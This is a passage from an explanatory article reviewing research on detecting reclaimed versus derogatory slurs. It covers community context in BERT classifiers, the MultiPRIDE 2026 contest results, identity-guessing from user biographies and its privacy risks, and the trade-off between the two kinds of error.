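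Many of the flags were also debatable. Only 47% of the English tweets that the combined system flagged using Claude were considered hateful by all three annotators.

The vocabulary can even make mistakes on reclaimed slurs more likely. Liartis and colleagues noticed that Wiktionary often omits recent changes, such as trans people's reclaimed use of the t-slur, and that Claude then described these uses as derogatory. They corrected the descriptions where they could. But their scores combine all kinds of harmless tweets, so how the corrections affected reclaimed slurs is unknown.

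### Adding the community's name

A slur on a car forum probably means something different from the same slur on a forum for mocking trans people. Kurrek, Saleem and Ruths (2022), in *Enriching Abusive Language Detection with Community Context*, tested whether a classifier could make use of which forum a comment came from. They trained BERT on their 39,811 Reddit comments containing slurs, first on the text alone and then with the subreddit's name added after it.

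This table shows how many comments of each kind the classifier labelled derogatory:

| | Comments | Text only | Community name added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derogatory | 20,531 | 88.1% | 88.1% |
| Reclaimed | 553 | 47.2% | 39.6% |
| Neither derogatory nor reclaimed | 16,729 | 10.3% | 9.0% |
| Homonym | 1,998 | 6.3% | 5.1% |

The classifier produced fewer false positives on all three kinds of harmless comment and caught just as much abuse. For example, it stopped flagging "[t-slur] here, some of us are actually really cool." But it still flagged two-fifths of the reclaimed uses. The improvement of almost 8 percentage points is also only about 42 comments.

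The totals also hide many new mistakes:

| | Mistakes corrected | New mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless comments | 765 | 480 |
| Derogatory comments | 599 | 587 |
| Total | 1,364 | 1,067 |

Adding the name produced nearly four new mistakes for every five it corrected. The classifier still caught 88.1% of derogatory comments, because the 599 it newly caught were nearly offset by the 587 it newly missed.

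Some of the new mistakes may come from relying too heavily on the community where a comment was posted. The derogatory comments that the classifier newly caught were mostly in hostile communities, and the harmless ones it stopped flagging were mostly in supportive ones. A classifier that has learned this pattern could miss insults from someone who joins a support forum to attack its members. It could also flag a gay man who uses a reclaimed slur while arguing with people on a hostile forum.

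Other new mistakes may be correct answers, because some of the annotators' labels were wrong, especially those for the trans parody forum. If the classifier used the forum's name to reach a better answer than the annotators did, this test would count that answer as wrong.

Adding the community's name as an input to a simpler classifier, which used word frequencies, left its accuracy at 80%. The classifier flagged fewer harmless comments but also fewer derogatory ones.

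The test probably overstates how well the method would work in an unfamiliar community, because the researchers spread each subreddit's comments across the training and test data. To help with small communities, they also tried adding the names of the five most similar subreddits. They measured similarity by how many active commenters two subreddits shared, which grouped supportive communities together and hostile ones together. Adding these names gave almost the same results as using one name. Because 8% of the subreddits supplied 80% of the comments, few comments came from the small communities where the extra names could have helped.

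### Training on reclaimed slurs

Those Reddit comments include very few reclaimed uses for a classifier to learn from. MultiPRIDE, a 19-team contest at EVALITA 2026, provided training data specifically for these uses. EVALITA is an Italian campaign for testing language software.

Ferrando, Draetta and colleagues (2026) collected 4,983 social media posts for *MultiPRIDE at EVALITA 2026*. They began with HurtLex's terms related to homosexuality and added others after consulting LGBTQ+ people. They then looked for posts that also contained words such as "pride" or "rainbow", since these seemed more likely to include reclaimed uses. Five native speakers judged whether the term in each post was reclaimed, and the majority judgment was used.

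Teams could use the text alone or, in Italian and Spanish, also the author's profile biography. The organisers' baseline was a BERT-type model for each language. This table gives the macro-F1 scores, which here average the F1 for reclaimed and other uses:

| | Italian | Spanish | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts | 1,811 | 1,461 | 1,711 |
| Labelled reclaimed | 19% | 15% | 9% |
| Annotator agreement (1 is perfect) | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
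| Baseline, text only | 87.3 | 70.0 | 57.6 |
| Best system, text only | 89.8 | 77.8 | 64.2 |
| Baseline, with biography | 89.8 | 69.7 | – |
| Best system, with biography | 90.2 | 73.8 | – |

The Italian scores are impressive, but a system could learn a great deal about which uses were reclaimed from the spelling of the word alone. In the test posts, an Italian slur for gay men was always reclaimed when two of its letters were swapped, but less than a third of the time when it was spelled as usual. "Trans" was reclaimed in only 5 of 456 cases.

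Crescenzi, Muti and Nozza (2026, *MilaNLP at MultiPRIDE*) came second in Italian, with a score of 89.6, using a simple classifier based on the frequency of words and short strings of letters. They conclude that reclaimed language in Italian posts depends heavily on explicit wording. That is true of these posts, but the organisers selected many of them for words like "pride" and acknowledge that systems may have learned such cues instead of recognising reclamation.

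Reclaimed uses were much harder to identify in English. *AVAHI at MultiPRIDE* (Alcántara, Garcia-Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) describes the winning system, which combined a database of reclaimed terms with a language model. The system labelled 67 of the English test posts as reclaimed, but only 22 of those labels were right, and it missed 37 other reclaimed uses.

Some of the English labels are also questionable. In one post labelled as reclaimed, the writer says they use the t-slur only when working on cars, which makes the word a homonym. Agreement was as low as 0.16, so five other people might have labelled many of the other posts differently.

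### Guessing who is speaking

Of the 24 systems that Ferrando and colleagues could compare with and without speakers' biographies, including their own baselines, 15 did worse with them. The largest gain was about 3 points and the largest loss about 15. Biographies should have helped, since whether a slur is reclaimed depends so much on the speaker, but several teams blamed biographies with no relevant information, such as "Music lover" or "Madrid".

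The AIWizards team tried to extract the relevant information first. Tedeschini and Fasulo (2026), in *AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE*, assumed that LGBTQ+ people are more likely to use these slurs in a reclaimed way, and built their system in stages:

1. They gave each tweet and biography to the language model DeepSeek-V3.2, which guessed whether the author belonged to the LGBTQ+ community. It answered yes for about 40% of the tweets in each language.
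2. They trained a BERT-type model, the *user encoder*, to reproduce those guesses.
3. They trained a similar model, the *text encoder*, to recognise reclaimed slurs.
4. They combined the two and trained the whole system to recognise reclaimed slurs.

Each encoder represents a post as a long list of numbers. The system combines the two lists with a *gate*, g, which sets how much weight each one gets:

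h = g × h(text) + (1 − g) × h(user)

For each post, the system calculates a gate value between 0 and 1 for every position in the lists. If the value is 0.8, the number in that position comes 80% from the text encoder and 20% from the user encoder.

The extra work didn't improve the results. In the team's tests, the average score was 88 in Italian and 64 in Spanish, compared with 90 and 67 for a single model. Tedeschini and Fasulo call the two approaches statistically equivalent because the differences weren't significant. But they averaged only five runs of each, which could easily be too few to detect a small loss. In the contest, their best Italian entry scored 85.6, about 4 points below the organisers' baseline, and their best Spanish entry almost matched the baseline.

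The system also mislabelled some obvious abuse as reclaimed. One such tweet called gay people by a slur and hoped the coronavirus would "clean up" among them. Tedeschini and Fasulo suggest that the system may have given too much weight to the user encoder, or that its training data had too few hostile uses of certain slurs.

Guessing an author's identity also puts their privacy at risk. Tedeschini and Fasulo describe their labels as signs of affiliation or solidarity, not as claims about anyone's identity, and used them only for training. But they asked DeepSeek directly whether the user was part of the LGBT community, and told it to consider the user's way of writing. They acknowledge the risks to privacy and consent, and the risk of stereotyping.

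A platform that used such a system would analyse every user's profile for signs of their sexual orientation or gender identity. If it stored the results, a leak could endanger people in countries that punish homosexuality, whether or not the guesses were right. People who keep their identity out of their biography for safety would also be more likely to have a reclaimed slur treated as abuse than people who are open about it.

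Even a correct guess about the writer's identity wouldn't show whether a slur is abusive, since a gay man can use a slur to insult another gay man. Adding the community's name avoids profiling individuals and has better evidence behind it, but it works only on sites divided into communities.

### Counting both kinds of mistake

A detector can avoid flagging reclaimed slurs by labelling nearly every text as reclaimed. Crescenzi and colleagues prompted Qwen 1.5B, a small language model, to classify 218 Italian tweets. It correctly labelled all 42 reclaimed uses, but it also labelled 174 of the other 176 tweets as reclaimed.

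The Spanish part of the contest contains less extreme examples. The test set had 88 reclaimed uses and 497 others, and the published rates for text-only systems work out to these counts:

| System | Reclaimed uses recognised (of 88) | Other uses labelled reclaimed (of 497) | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVAHI | 80 | 116 | 71.2 |
| Challenger | 77 | 132 | 67.7 |
| Organisers' baseline | 70 | 104 | 70.0 |
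| The Hate Busters (best entry) | 52 | 28 | 77.8 |
| HateItOff (second entry) | 23 | 15 | 64.4 |

The Hate Busters' system missed 36 reclaimed uses and AVAHI's missed only eight, but the Hate Busters won because their system made far fewer mistakes on the other posts. An LGBTQ+ forum might reasonably prefer AVAHI's system.

The trade-off isn't completely fixed, since AVAHI's system did better than Challenger's on both counts. But moving a system's threshold can usually make it more lenient or stricter. *Challenger at MultiPRIDE* (Bayrami Asl Tekanlou, Bakhtiyarzadeh and Razmara, 2026) tried thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9 and chose the one with the best F1 on held-out data. That suits a contest, but F1 doesn't account for how much harm each kind of mistake does.

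The contest's counts also don't measure how much abuse a platform would let through, because the 497 other uses include neutral mentions of words such as "gay" and "trans", as well as posts by people describing abuse they have received. In one Spanish post labelled as not reclaimed, the writer complains that people in a passing parade shouted a slur at him. Leaving this post online would not be a mistake, even if it had been wrongly labelled as reclaimed.

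To judge a remedy, researchers need to report both the false-positive and false-negative rates for posts containing the same slurs. They should also count homonyms, quotations and reclaimed uses separately, because reclaimed uses are often too rare to affect the total.

With the community's name added, the classifier from Kurrek and colleagues still flagged about 219 reclaimed comments. If a more lenient threshold stopped flagging all of them but missed an extra 1% of the derogatory comments, it would let through another 205 derogatory comments, almost as many as the reclaimed comments it correctly allowed. On a support forum, where reclaimed uses are more common and attacks are rarer, the same change could correctly allow many more comments than it wrongly let through.
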